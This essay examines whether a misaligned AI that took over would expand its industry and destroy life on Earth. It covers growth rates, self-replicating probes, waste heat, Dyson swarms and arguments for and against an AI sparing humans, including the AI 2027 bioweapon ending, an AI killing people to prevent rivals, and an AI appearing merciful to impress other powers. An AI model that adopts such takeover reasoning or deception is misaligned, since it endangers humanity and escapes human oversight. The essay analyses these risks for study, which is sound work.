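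| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years from today's power use to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Middle of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | 22 |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate and *The Industrial Explosion* | 44 |
| 2 years | Binder's estimate without fossil fuels, rounded up | 88 |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 264 |
| 10 years | An assumed slow case | 440 |

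Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario for dismantling Mercury involves about 55 doublings in 31 years, or one every seven months. Binder thinks an automated economy on Earth might grow about that fast, but the machines on Mercury would have to do so with no air and no existing factories.

The first doublings would also take longer than later ones. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double once such AI existed, and two more to double again. After a few doublings, he expects AI to have changed the technology so much that tables from 2017 no longer apply. His work does not show that growth could continue at one doubling a year for 44 years, most of them in space.

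Others have questioned how fast or how likely such growth would be. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that it underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for a solar-powered factory, because the panels must first collect the energy needed to make more panels, and sunlight limits how fast they can do so. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an online forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

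That is a fair criticism if the question is what will happen on Earth this century. Binder answers that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich, so someone would allow it. This explains the incentive, but the calculation still assumes an AI that does not yet exist. The exact rate hardly matters for spreading to other galaxies, because even the slow case of 440 years is very short compared with a flight of millions of years.

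### What exists in late 2026

The economic data show no sign of this kind of growth yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators of an AI-driven transformation, reported no decisive evidence of one in July 2026. Robots are getting cheaper and more capable. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that could fully replace a worker on $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. But he wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to doing everything people can.

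Work on putting computers in space is at an early stage. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia data-centre chip in November 2025, and in the same month Google announced plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. An orbital data centre would give an AI electricity and computing capacity away from the ground, which might make it harder to switch off. It would not help the AI replicate, because people on Earth make the chips and the rockets.

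The craft in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan are also far beyond current technology. Even the slowest would travel about 5,000 times as fast as a typical interplanetary probe. Olson mentions two research projects, Breakthrough Starshot and NASA's Starlight, that aim to push tiny craft to a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but neither has launched one.

No factory can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models are getting better at copying their own software from one computer to another. But they depend on computers that someone else has made. A replicating factory would also have to make its own chips, motors, bearings, lubricants and solar cells, and the machines that make those.

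A factory that can make nearly everything it needs may still depend on huge imports. If a factory on Mercury could produce 99 percent of a Dyson swarm by mass, the 1 percent it had to import would come to more than 10²¹ kg, about 2 percent of the mass of the Moon. A factory near Earth could start with imported chips and learn to make them later, but a probe in another galaxy has no supplier, so it must be able to make every part from the start.

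Some materials may also be scarce. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder replies to such worries that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. He also argues in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the published version of his interview, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. This is plausible where engineers can find substitutes, as they often have when a metal became expensive, but less reassuring for a small replicator that has only the elements it finds on an asteroid.

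### Would the copies stay the same?

Olson points out that probes could spread even if they were small, cheap and fallible, as long as a few survived the journey and found somewhere to land. A probe that breaks down on the way is a small loss, and its owner can send another. A probe that arrives safely with a slightly altered goal is a more serious problem, because it passes the error on to all its descendants.

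The chance that the original goal survives depends heavily on the number of generations. If each generation has a 99.9 percent chance of passing the goal on intact, the chance that it survives two generations is 99.8 percent. If the probes cross the galaxy in a thousand hops, with a new generation at each, it falls to 37 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg see this as an advantage of their plan, in which nearly every probe flies directly to its target, so there are few generations in which the goal could change.

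But they count only generations of probes. To build a Dyson swarm out of half of Mercury, a 30-gram replicator has to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁴, or 82 doublings, and any doubling could introduce errors. Machines in one solar system could compare their instructions and destroy any copy that differed from the rest, but machines in distant galaxies could not. Ord regards a gradual drift in values as a serious risk for any civilisation that spreads so far.

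### Why machines travel more easily than organisms

Machines are much better suited to these journeys than people are. A probe can switch itself off for most of the trip, while a crew needs air, food and a working society. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, because the crew would have children and the factory could build another ship. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have what they call a "whole host of social problems".

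Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, but at 99 percent of the speed of light it slows only by a factor of seven, so a trip to Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would still take about 350,000 years for the people on board. Going closer to the speed of light would shorten the trip for them, but as Ord explains, it would take more energy, make collisions with dust more violent and make it harder to stop.

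People also can't withstand the acceleration of a gun launch. At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, a craft needs about 0.15 light years to reach half the speed of light. A probe that could withstand 100,000 times that acceleration would need about 14 million km, roughly a quarter of the distance from Mercury to the Sun. That is still very long for a gun, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest lasers or particle beams instead.

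A machine's instructions weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world, which would fit into less than three grams of DNA. Living things could also travel as data. Olson imagines probes that carry the genetic data of people, plants and animals, along with the information needed to rebuild human minds, and recreate them all on arrival. The machines would have to arrive first and build habitats, so whether any organisms followed would depend on the machines' goals.

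## Why would an expanding machine industry kill life on Earth?

Link 4 of the chain is the claim that an AI's expansion would harm biological life. The AI might kill people on purpose, because they could attack it or build a rival. It might take the land and materials that living things need. Or its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, by heating it, polluting its air or blocking its sunlight. An AI that only wanted to get rid of people could do so before it had built much, and might leave the forests and oceans as they are. Waste heat would kill far more species, but not until industry had grown several hundredfold.

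### People as a threat

An AI that wants no rivals has a motive to act against people, because they could build one. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would be easier than protecting all the AI's infrastructure against whatever people built next, or monitoring people who were trying to avoid detection. He and Yudkowsky add on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that people could explode nuclear weapons near that infrastructure.

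This gives an AI a reason to disarm people, but not necessarily to kill them. Soares and Yudkowsky describe the goal as removing humanity's ability to create powerful AIs, or becoming so strong that no newcomer could cause even slight trouble. Building a superintelligence takes enormous amounts of electricity and advanced chips, which very few factories make. An AI that destroyed those factories and controlled the power stations would remove most of the danger. It would have more reason to kill people if it were in a hurry or too weak to guard what it had taken.

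Paul Christiano, who helped create the training method behind ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction in a reply to Soares. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would hardly notice the threat. He thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is conflict between AIs. An AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals could end up with a much larger share of all resources, so it might not slow down to protect anyone. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. But if Soares is right, his own argument about rivals applies only briefly, since an AI with a decisive lead would soon have little to fear from anything people could build.

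The danger from this motive is therefore greatest early on, once an AI's robots can replace human workers but while people can still do it serious damage. Before then, the AI can't kill the people who run its power stations without losing its electricity. Later, it may have such a vast industry of its own that it doesn't need to kill them. It would have no reason of this kind to harm other species, which can't build computers. A disease that infected only people would leave most of the biosphere alive, though a nuclear war would not.

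### Land, food and fuel

Even before its industry had grown, an AI could take resources that people depend on. Amadori and colleagues quote *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and others, which describes AI systems seizing the electric grid and later levelling cities to make room for data centres, partly because cities contain so much building material. Without electricity, people would lose pumped water, refrigeration and much of their fertiliser. Billions of people could die even if most wild species survived.

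If the AI then built solar farms, it would compete with plants for land. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, estimates that the best sites on Earth receive an average of about 200 watts of usable sunlight per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, each square metre supplies 40 watts. Covering all 150 million square kilometres of land would supply at most

1.5 × 10¹⁴ m² × 40 W/m² = 6 × 10¹⁵ W

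which is about 300 times what people use today, or eight doublings. Half the land would be gone one doubling earlier. This would kill nearly all land plants and the animals that depend on them, while most ocean life could survive until the panels spread to the sea.

Bardi expects solar panels to go first to deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is decent for people but poor for solar power because it is cloudy, humid or far from the equator. That would delay the conflict over farmland, but wouldn't prevent it if the AI kept growing on Earth.

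Living matter is also fuel. At the 10⁸ joules per square metre that Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimated, everything alive on land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. That would supply humanity's present power use for 24 years, or for 17 days after power use had doubled nine times. The Sun gives off as much in 40 millionths of a second. Soares replies that an AI could still use the energy to speed up its work a little. This is true of an indifferent AI early in its growth, but its other energy sources would soon make the fuel trivial. All human bodies together hold only enough energy for about three days of today's power use, so losing their land is a greater danger to people than being used for their atoms.

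Using the Earth as raw material would kill everything on it, including microbes deep underground. Lifting all the Earth's matter out of its own gravity would take about 2 × 10³² joules, roughly a week of the Sun's entire output. No AI could do that until it had built most of a Dyson swarm, and Mercury alone has enough material for the swarm.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much the surface would warm:

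ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the present mean surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and ΔT is the rise. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Human energy use today produces a Q of about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added have an effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as large.

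Now suppose that power use on Earth grows from 2 × 10¹³ watts until the waste heat equals the sunlight that the planet absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. That takes

log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 12.6 doublings

The Earth must then radiate twice as much energy. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature rises by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. The planet's effective temperature, the one a distant observer would infer from its total radiation, goes from about 255 to 303 kelvin. The greenhouse effect makes the surface warmer than that. If it stayed as strong as it is now, the mean surface temperature would reach about 342 kelvin, or 69°C.

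Much of the damage would come earlier, as the formula shows when applied to the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other studies.

| Doublings from today | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Surface warming | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9% | 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity |
| 10.1 | 18% | 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 12.1 | 72% | 42°C | Oceans begin to lose their water to space |
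| 12.6 | 100% | 54°C | As above, but faster |

If industry doubled every year, it would reach the first threshold in nine years and the last less than four years later. If it doubled every decade, it would take 90 years to reach the first.

The calculation leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam therefore regard their figures as underestimates. They checked the formula against a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. However, the formula gives the planet's eventual temperature. Oceans warm slowly, so with a doubling every year the actual temperature would lag behind.

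How much an industry heats the planet also depends on its power source. Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so nearly all of it is extra heat. Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm the surface by about 27°C. A solar-powered industry would therefore kill plants by blocking their light well before it reached the higher temperatures in the table. A fusion-powered industry could keep the planet cool by shading it from the Sun, but that would kill the plants too.

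Heat is a problem for machines too. A power station with a hot side at 800 kelvin can turn at most 64 percent of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 kelvin, and at most 57 percent when they are at 342. Computers also become harder to cool. An AI would therefore have its own reasons to limit the warming, but its limit might not be low enough for people.

In the extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as The Spectator summarises it, fusion generators copy themselves every hour and the oceans boil. By the formula, the mean surface temperature would reach 100°C with less than one doubling beyond those in the table. At that level of waste heat, the oceans would take about 500 years to boil dry, but people would have died long before then.

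Changes to the air could do harm sooner than waste heat. Christiano finds it much more plausible that by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate before a Dyson swarm killed people. Greenhouse gases already warm the planet far more than waste heat does, so an industry that grew even partly on fossil fuels would reach dangerous temperatures after fewer doublings in size. Machines don't breathe, so an AI would have little reason of its own to filter out poisons. Suffocation is a more distant danger, because burning everything alive on land would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

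### Darkness

A Dyson swarm could kill life on Earth by blocking sunlight. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze once the AI had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, between the Sun and the Earth. The machines build most of the swarm in the last few years, so the sky would stay almost as bright as it is now until construction was nearly complete. Then plants would stop growing and the animals that eat them would starve, unless the AI left a small gap to let sunlight reach the Earth.

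It is less certain that the Earth would freeze. Collectors must give off heat equal to nearly all the energy they don't store or send elsewhere. If they radiated all the energy they collected evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive as much energy as before, but as infrared instead of visible light. A planet that absorbed all of this infrared would settle at about 5°C. It would be colder if the AI used much of the power to launch probes or pointed its radiators away from the Earth. Whether or not the Earth froze, microbes that live on chemical energy from rocks and deep-sea vents would outlast almost everything else.

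### Would the machines leave?

Much of this harm depends on machines staying on Earth, and some people expect them to go elsewhere. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, told a conference that most resources are in space, not in "our thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He noted that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He had earlier predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. Tipler (2015) writes in *AI's Will Save Us All* that machines, unlike animals, are suited to life away from the Earth.

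Bardi develops this idea from a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled organisms in one flask with the same food, and one species died out. Competitors can coexist if they live in different places, as grass survives on mountains above the height where trees stop growing. Bardi thinks machines would mostly settle in space, where a solar panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre without night or clouds, about seven times as much as at the best sites on Earth. They could get minerals from the Moon and asteroids, whose weak gravity makes launches easier. He admits that people would inherit a planet with few minerals left to mine, and that nothing biological would survive if machines covered the Earth with panels instead.

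The usual reply is that all the factories are on Earth, and an AI would need them to build its first rockets and off-world machines. It could also mine both the asteroids and the Earth, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares told Tipler, and a machine that is better than people at mining asteroids would probably be better at mining the Earth too. Even if every machine left, a swarm around the Sun could still block Earth's sunlight. An AI trying to prevent rivals would also still have to guard, disarm or kill the people it left behind.

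These replies show that space does not make the Earth safe, but not that heavy industry would stay here for long. Moving it early might be more efficient. Lifting a kilogram free of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules. Even if launches wasted 90 percent of their energy, sending a million tonnes of equipment into space would take only as much energy as the world now uses in nine hours. In space, each solar panel would get more sunlight, and the AI would have no shortage of room and no people in the way.

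The hard part of leaving Earth is building equipment that can grow without further supplies from it. If a self-sufficient factory could weigh a few hundred tonnes, an AI could leave after hardly any industrial growth on Earth. If self-sufficiency required something like a whole modern economy, the AI would have to stay longer. Suppose industry doubles every year on Earth but every two years in space. An AI that moved all further growth into space after three doublings would warm the Earth by about 0.1°C. If it waited until after nine, it would warm the Earth by about 6°C, but its industry would reach any larger size six years sooner. Moving early would cause no delay if industry grew as fast in space as on Earth. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

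An AI with no rivals could probably accept a delay of either length, but one racing other AIs might not. Better resources in space are therefore a good reason to doubt that machines would keep growing on Earth until the oceans boiled. They are a weaker reason to expect machines to leave farmland alone, and no reason to think machines would tolerate people who could threaten them. Orban, in *Superintelligence*, finds hope in the idea that AI systems orbiting the Sun would leave the Earth in peace, but he still wants people to instil respect and benevolence in them first.

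### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes such a catastrophe. Its writers warn that "much of this is guesswork". They developed it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and also wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI called Consensus-1 takes over. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are too much in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

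The AI deliberately kills people with weapons in a conflict over land, and other species lose their habitats to the factories. The deaths come before any large expansion into space, so the ending does not depend on link 3 of the chain. This timing fits the period of greatest danger, when an AI no longer needs human workers but people are still in its way.

Some details are less convincing. A million square kilometres of panels on good land would supply about 4 × 10¹³ watts, twice what humanity uses now. Adding that much in three months would require growth far faster than one doubling a year, unless the AI already had a very large industry. Although icecaps are good places to cool computers, they are poor places for solar power. Dark panels there would also warm the planet more than panels on darker ground, because they would absorb sunlight that the ice now reflects.

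Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects mainly to the biological attack. He thinks its success is far from certain if both sides have advanced AI. This is a good objection if people have AI systems they can trust to detect diseases and design defences, but it is much weaker if those systems are on the attacker's side. Even if people survived the attack, Consensus-1 would control the factories and could then take the farmland.

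## Might an AI spare life because sparing it costs so little?

Link 5 of the chain is the claim that nothing would lead the machines to spare life. Many people doubt this because an AI with the whole solar system at its disposal, and later perhaps billions of galaxies, would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. That is true of a patient AI, but it would still need some reason to make even a small sacrifice, and most of the dispute is about whether it would have one.

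### One part in 2.2 billion

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that strikes its disc. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share it catches is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI with a complete Dyson swarm could let that light through and keep all the rest.

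The AI would give up more than this if it simply left a hole in the swarm. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so a hole at Mercury's distance that showed the Earth the whole Sun would take up about one part in 73,000 of the swarm. Most of the light coming through would miss the Earth, and the AI would need more collectors farther out to catch it. It would also have to aim its waste heat away from the Earth. If the swarm gave off heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would absorb that heat as well as its normal sunlight, for a total of about 2.4 times the energy it absorbs now, and life on the surface would die. All this would take only a small share of the AI's resources, but it would have to design the swarm deliberately to spare the Earth.

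An AI that spared the Earth would give up more in matter than in sunlight. The Earth has about half the total mass of the four rocky planets, though only one part in 330,000 of the Sun's. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that our descendants will one day take the Sun apart, even if people stay in power. An AI that did so and spared life would have to light the Earth some other way, which would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 8,000 times the power people use today.

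### The price of waiting

An AI that plans to spread beyond the solar system would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If each of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's reachable universe had a hundred billion stars like the Sun, the Earth's sunlight would be about one part in 4 × 10³⁰ of the total. But if the AI slowed its industry to keep the Earth livable, its first probes would leave later, and a few galaxies would pass out of reach. At the rate Ord calculated, a year's delay would put about one part in five billion of the galaxies out of reach, and a month's delay about one part in 60 billion.

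Bostrom considered the same trade-off for humanity in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than a hundred trillion possible human lives. Yet he concluded that for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The lives lost by waiting, though enormous in number, are a tiny share of those still possible. The same reasoning would apply to an AI with an open-ended goal.

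In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI would probably lose less than a month by keeping people alive, and very likely less than a year. He thinks it would probably give up less than a billionth of its eventual resources to preserve the Earth. If it kept people only as uploads, which are computer simulations made from scans of their brains, it might give up about a trillionth.

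| What the AI does | Approximate cost as a share of everything it could obtain |
|---|---|
| Delays its expansion by a year | One part in 5 billion |
| Delays its expansion by a month | One part in 60 billion |
| Keeps people only as uploads | One part in a trillion |
| Lets the Earth's sunlight through, with no delay | One part in 4 × 10³⁰ |

Sparing people therefore takes less energy than sparing the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs 800 billion watts, or about 4 percent of today's power use. If crops turned 1 percent of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take a hundred times as much power, still only a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI with a very slight concern for people could put them in shelters and let its industry boil the oceans. If its concern covered only humans,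 it would not protect wild animals and plants.

People might still be a threat to the AI, since they had already built one superintelligence and might build another. Carl Shulman answers, in the debate under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that even several superintelligent guards for every human would add little to the resources needed to feed humanity.

All these figures assume an AI that is almost perfectly patient. If it discounts the future by just 0.0012 percent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it could gain by one part in a million, about 60,000 times as much as the galaxies lost in that month account for. At 10 percent a year, the reduction is nearly 1 percent. Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI could give up a lot by sparing people, but adds that it would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal instead. An AI racing others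 for the same resources could also lose much of its share by waiting.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In 2024, Yudkowsky answered the argument that an AI might spare life because it would lose so little by doing so. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. One part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but whether he does depends on whether he wants to, which has very little to do with his wealth. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its swarm would have slightly less power for everything else, and the size of the solar system gives it no reason to accept that loss.

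Readers objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity and might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because Arnault chooses causes he cares about. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could fund only about 2.2 billion projects, far fewer than the number of possible projects.

This refutes the idea that the size of space alone would keep humans safe, but it does not show that an AI would be unwilling to give up the few resources needed to spare them. Humans are not a random choice among the things an AI could care about, since people would have built it and trained it largely on human writing.

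A simple rule separates the two questions. Let v be the value the AI puts on leaving people alive and c the cost of doing so, both as a share of everything it could achieve. It spares them if

v > c

If sparing people takes one part in five billion of the AI's resources, a v of one in a million is 5,000 times what the AI needs to spare them. A v of zero is never enough, however small that share is. If v is even slightly negative, the AI will kill people even when it gains no resources by doing so. The fewer resources it takes to spare people, the more their fate depends on the AI's exact preferences about them, whether favorable or hostile.

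"Slight" is also relative. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would lose a few galaxies by waiting a year. For it to wait, its slight concern for people would have to outweigh everything it could make from those galaxies.

### Would it care a little?

Christiano thinks an AI could easily care enough about people to spare them. He guesses that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the human economy is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argues that minds seem to acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He knows of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing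 at all.

*Niceness is unnatural* traces human kindness to particular social conditions. People can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants a deal, so those who don't care do worse. An AI that developed under other conditions might lack this kindness. Yudkowsky has listed other accidents of history that made humans kind, such as that we use empathy to work out what others are thinking and that we tend to live among allies.

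Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some kindness-promoting factors of their own. AI systems in particular learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and train in a setting where kindness to humans earns approval. He does find one of Yudkowsky's points persuasive. Human kindness evolved while our ancestors were not very clever, and evolution then had little time to remove it, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable. Further training could eventually remove the AI's kindness, but only if developers rewarded results that kindness got in the way of. Some of today's training may come close to this, because it rewards agents for finishing tasks by whatever means the tests allow.

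In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would keep actual humans alive. People who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature a great deal. An AI that cared about people in a similar way might replace them with an improved version. It is also unclear what it would mean to satisfy the preferences of existing people. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. If it simply granted people's wishes, many might ruin themselves before they were wise enough to choose well.

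This problem remains even if sparing people takes very few resources. Suppose an AI values leaving people as they are at one part in a million and replacing them with a more cheerful species at 1.2 parts in a million. That difference is 200 times as large as the billionth of its resources that preserving the Earth might take, so the AI will replace people even if doing so takes more resources than sparing them.

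Christiano responds that an ordinary person trying to help another creature would notice if the creature hated the help, and would try something else. He does not think a helper needs a deep theory of what others would want on reflection to avoid murdering them. That seems right about helpers who care what the creature itself wants. But an AI might instead care about human faces, conversations or a certain kind of brain activity because its training made those prominent, and it would have no reason to stop when people objected. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI with stray preferences about people might keep and distort them instead of killing them. Biological life would survive in that case, but people would not decide their own future.

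Whether Christiano is right depends on how training shapes a system's values, and no experiment has yet tested whether an AI with real power over people would care about them. The behaviour of current language models gives his view some support, since they recognise human interests and usually act on them when nothing else is at stake. That suggests much more concern for people than the trillionth his argument requires. But nobody knows whether this behaviour comes from a preference that would last if the system became much more powerful.

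### Promises made before a takeover

An AI might also spare people because it had agreed to. While it was still too weak to be sure of winning, it could promise to leave humanity the Earth if people helped it or didn't resist. Greenblatt notes that an AI might want to keep human allies during a transition, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

But people could not enforce such a deal after a takeover. Thompson's AI buys zinc instead of stealing it because people can punish theft, and by then they couldn't. The AI would honor the deal only if it cared about keeping its word, if someone else could hold it to account, or if it had bound itself before it won. It might, for example, bind itself by rewriting its goals so that it would never harm people, and letting people inspect the change. But people would need to read an AI's goals well enough to tell a real commitment from a fake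 one, and people with that skill might have prevented the takeover.

Bargains are more useful in the other direction. While people still hold power, they can pay an AI to work honestly or to admit that its goals differ from theirs, and the AI can see whether they pay. Greenblatt does not count a transfer of power as a takeover if the AI gained it by trading with people and largely kept its side of the deal.

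### Ten planets for sparing one

A stranger proposal is to make an AI behave well by making it unsure whether its victory is real. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed a version of it in *Superintelligence*.

Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and settles a large part of the universe. Humanity could then run many simulations of societies like ours that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these, a misaligned AI would take over the simulated world. If it then prevented other dangerous AIs, left people free on Earth, and rewrote its own code to ensure it would leave them free for at least a billion years, the people running the simulation would give it ten real planets to use more or less as it liked. If it harmed people,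 or first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, they would stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over our world would not know whether it was in such a test. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is simulated. If p is the probability of a simulation, it should spare people when

10p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Once the AI had rewritten its code, it would go on sparing the Earth even if it later became certain that its world was real.

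This offer works only if people can give away enough planets. Suppose people keep control of AI in a share q of worlds like ours, and each of those worlds runs N simulations. The AI gains by sparing people if 10Nq is greater than 1 − q, which means that the 10N planets each successful world gives away must exceed the odds against success. If people succeed in one world in five, each successful world must offer more than four planets, and if they succeed in one in a hundred, more than 99. Soares considers a case in which success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row. Each successful world would then need about 4 × 10²² planets, more than there are stars in the reachable universe on the count used above.

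Matolcsi does not believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that the AI should count from a much earlier starting point, because even if our own path is already set, history could have gone very differently over the past 200 years. Soares also thinks the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi answers that a few people could use their own share to run the simulations, and he promises to do so.

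The arithmetic works, but the AI must also believe that whoever runs the simulation would reward kindness. A misaligned AI in control of some other world might simulate moments like this to learn about its possible rivals, and it would have no interest in rewarding mercy. Matolcsi thinks that descendants of humanity have at least as good a reason to run such simulations. The AI would have to decide whether kindness would be rewarded without any evidence from outside its own world, and might reasonably ignore bargains of this kind. Even an AI persuaded by the argument might kill nearly everyone, because Matolcsi would still give it two planets, instead of ten, for keeping only a small population alive and free.

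### Other powers and distant buyers

An AI that expected to meet other civilisations might spare the species that built it, because doing so would take few resources and would be evidence that weaker parties can trust it. Another AI that feared becoming the weaker party would be wary of one that had destroyed its makers. This answers the usual objection that other powers would care about its treatment of those who can bargain, which people could not do. The motive is reasonable for a cautious AI, but it mainly requires the AI to look merciful, and for that it could keep people's genetic data and rebuild a population shortly before any visitors arrived.

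Other civilisations might also reward the AI directly for keeping humans alive. Some writers extend this to civilisations that could never exchange a signal with the AI. In what they call acausal trade, each side works out what the other would want and provides it, expecting the other to reason the same way. The simulation bargain is one form of this. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about the survival of species like ours, and only a tiny fraction of them would need to devote any resources to it.

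Soares argues that such buyers would have many other things to spend on and no particular reason to choose us. He finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and later sell them to aliens, and he thinks humanity might get some small future in an alien zoo. He still calls this death, because most people would not feel they had survived if a machine destroyed their body and sold a copy of their mind a billion years later.

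The same limitation applies to the value of life as information. Life on Earth is the product of about four billion years of evolution, and an AI might want to study it, if only to predict what aliens are like. Shulman mentions scientific value among the reasons that could justify a small sacrifice. But curiosity is a better reason to record genomes, brains and ecosystems before destroying them than to keep them alive, since an AI with good enough records could run its experiments on copies. It might keep some living specimens in case the records had missed something, but a few thousand people would be plenty.

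### If AI takes over, how many people die?

Greenblatt has put numbers on these considerations, in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". His figures are all conditional on misaligned AI having taken over. He counts an upload as a survivor only if the person would accept it, and counts someone as dead if the AI has rewired their brain into a different person's. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

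He thinks it 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because others would pay it to. He sees about a 15 to 20 percent chance that this motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against others. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

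| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AI's industry | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth has not caused extinction | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |
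| All causes together | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The last row follows from the others, with some rounding. If the chance of extinction is 25 percent, and about 35 percent of people die in the remaining cases, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

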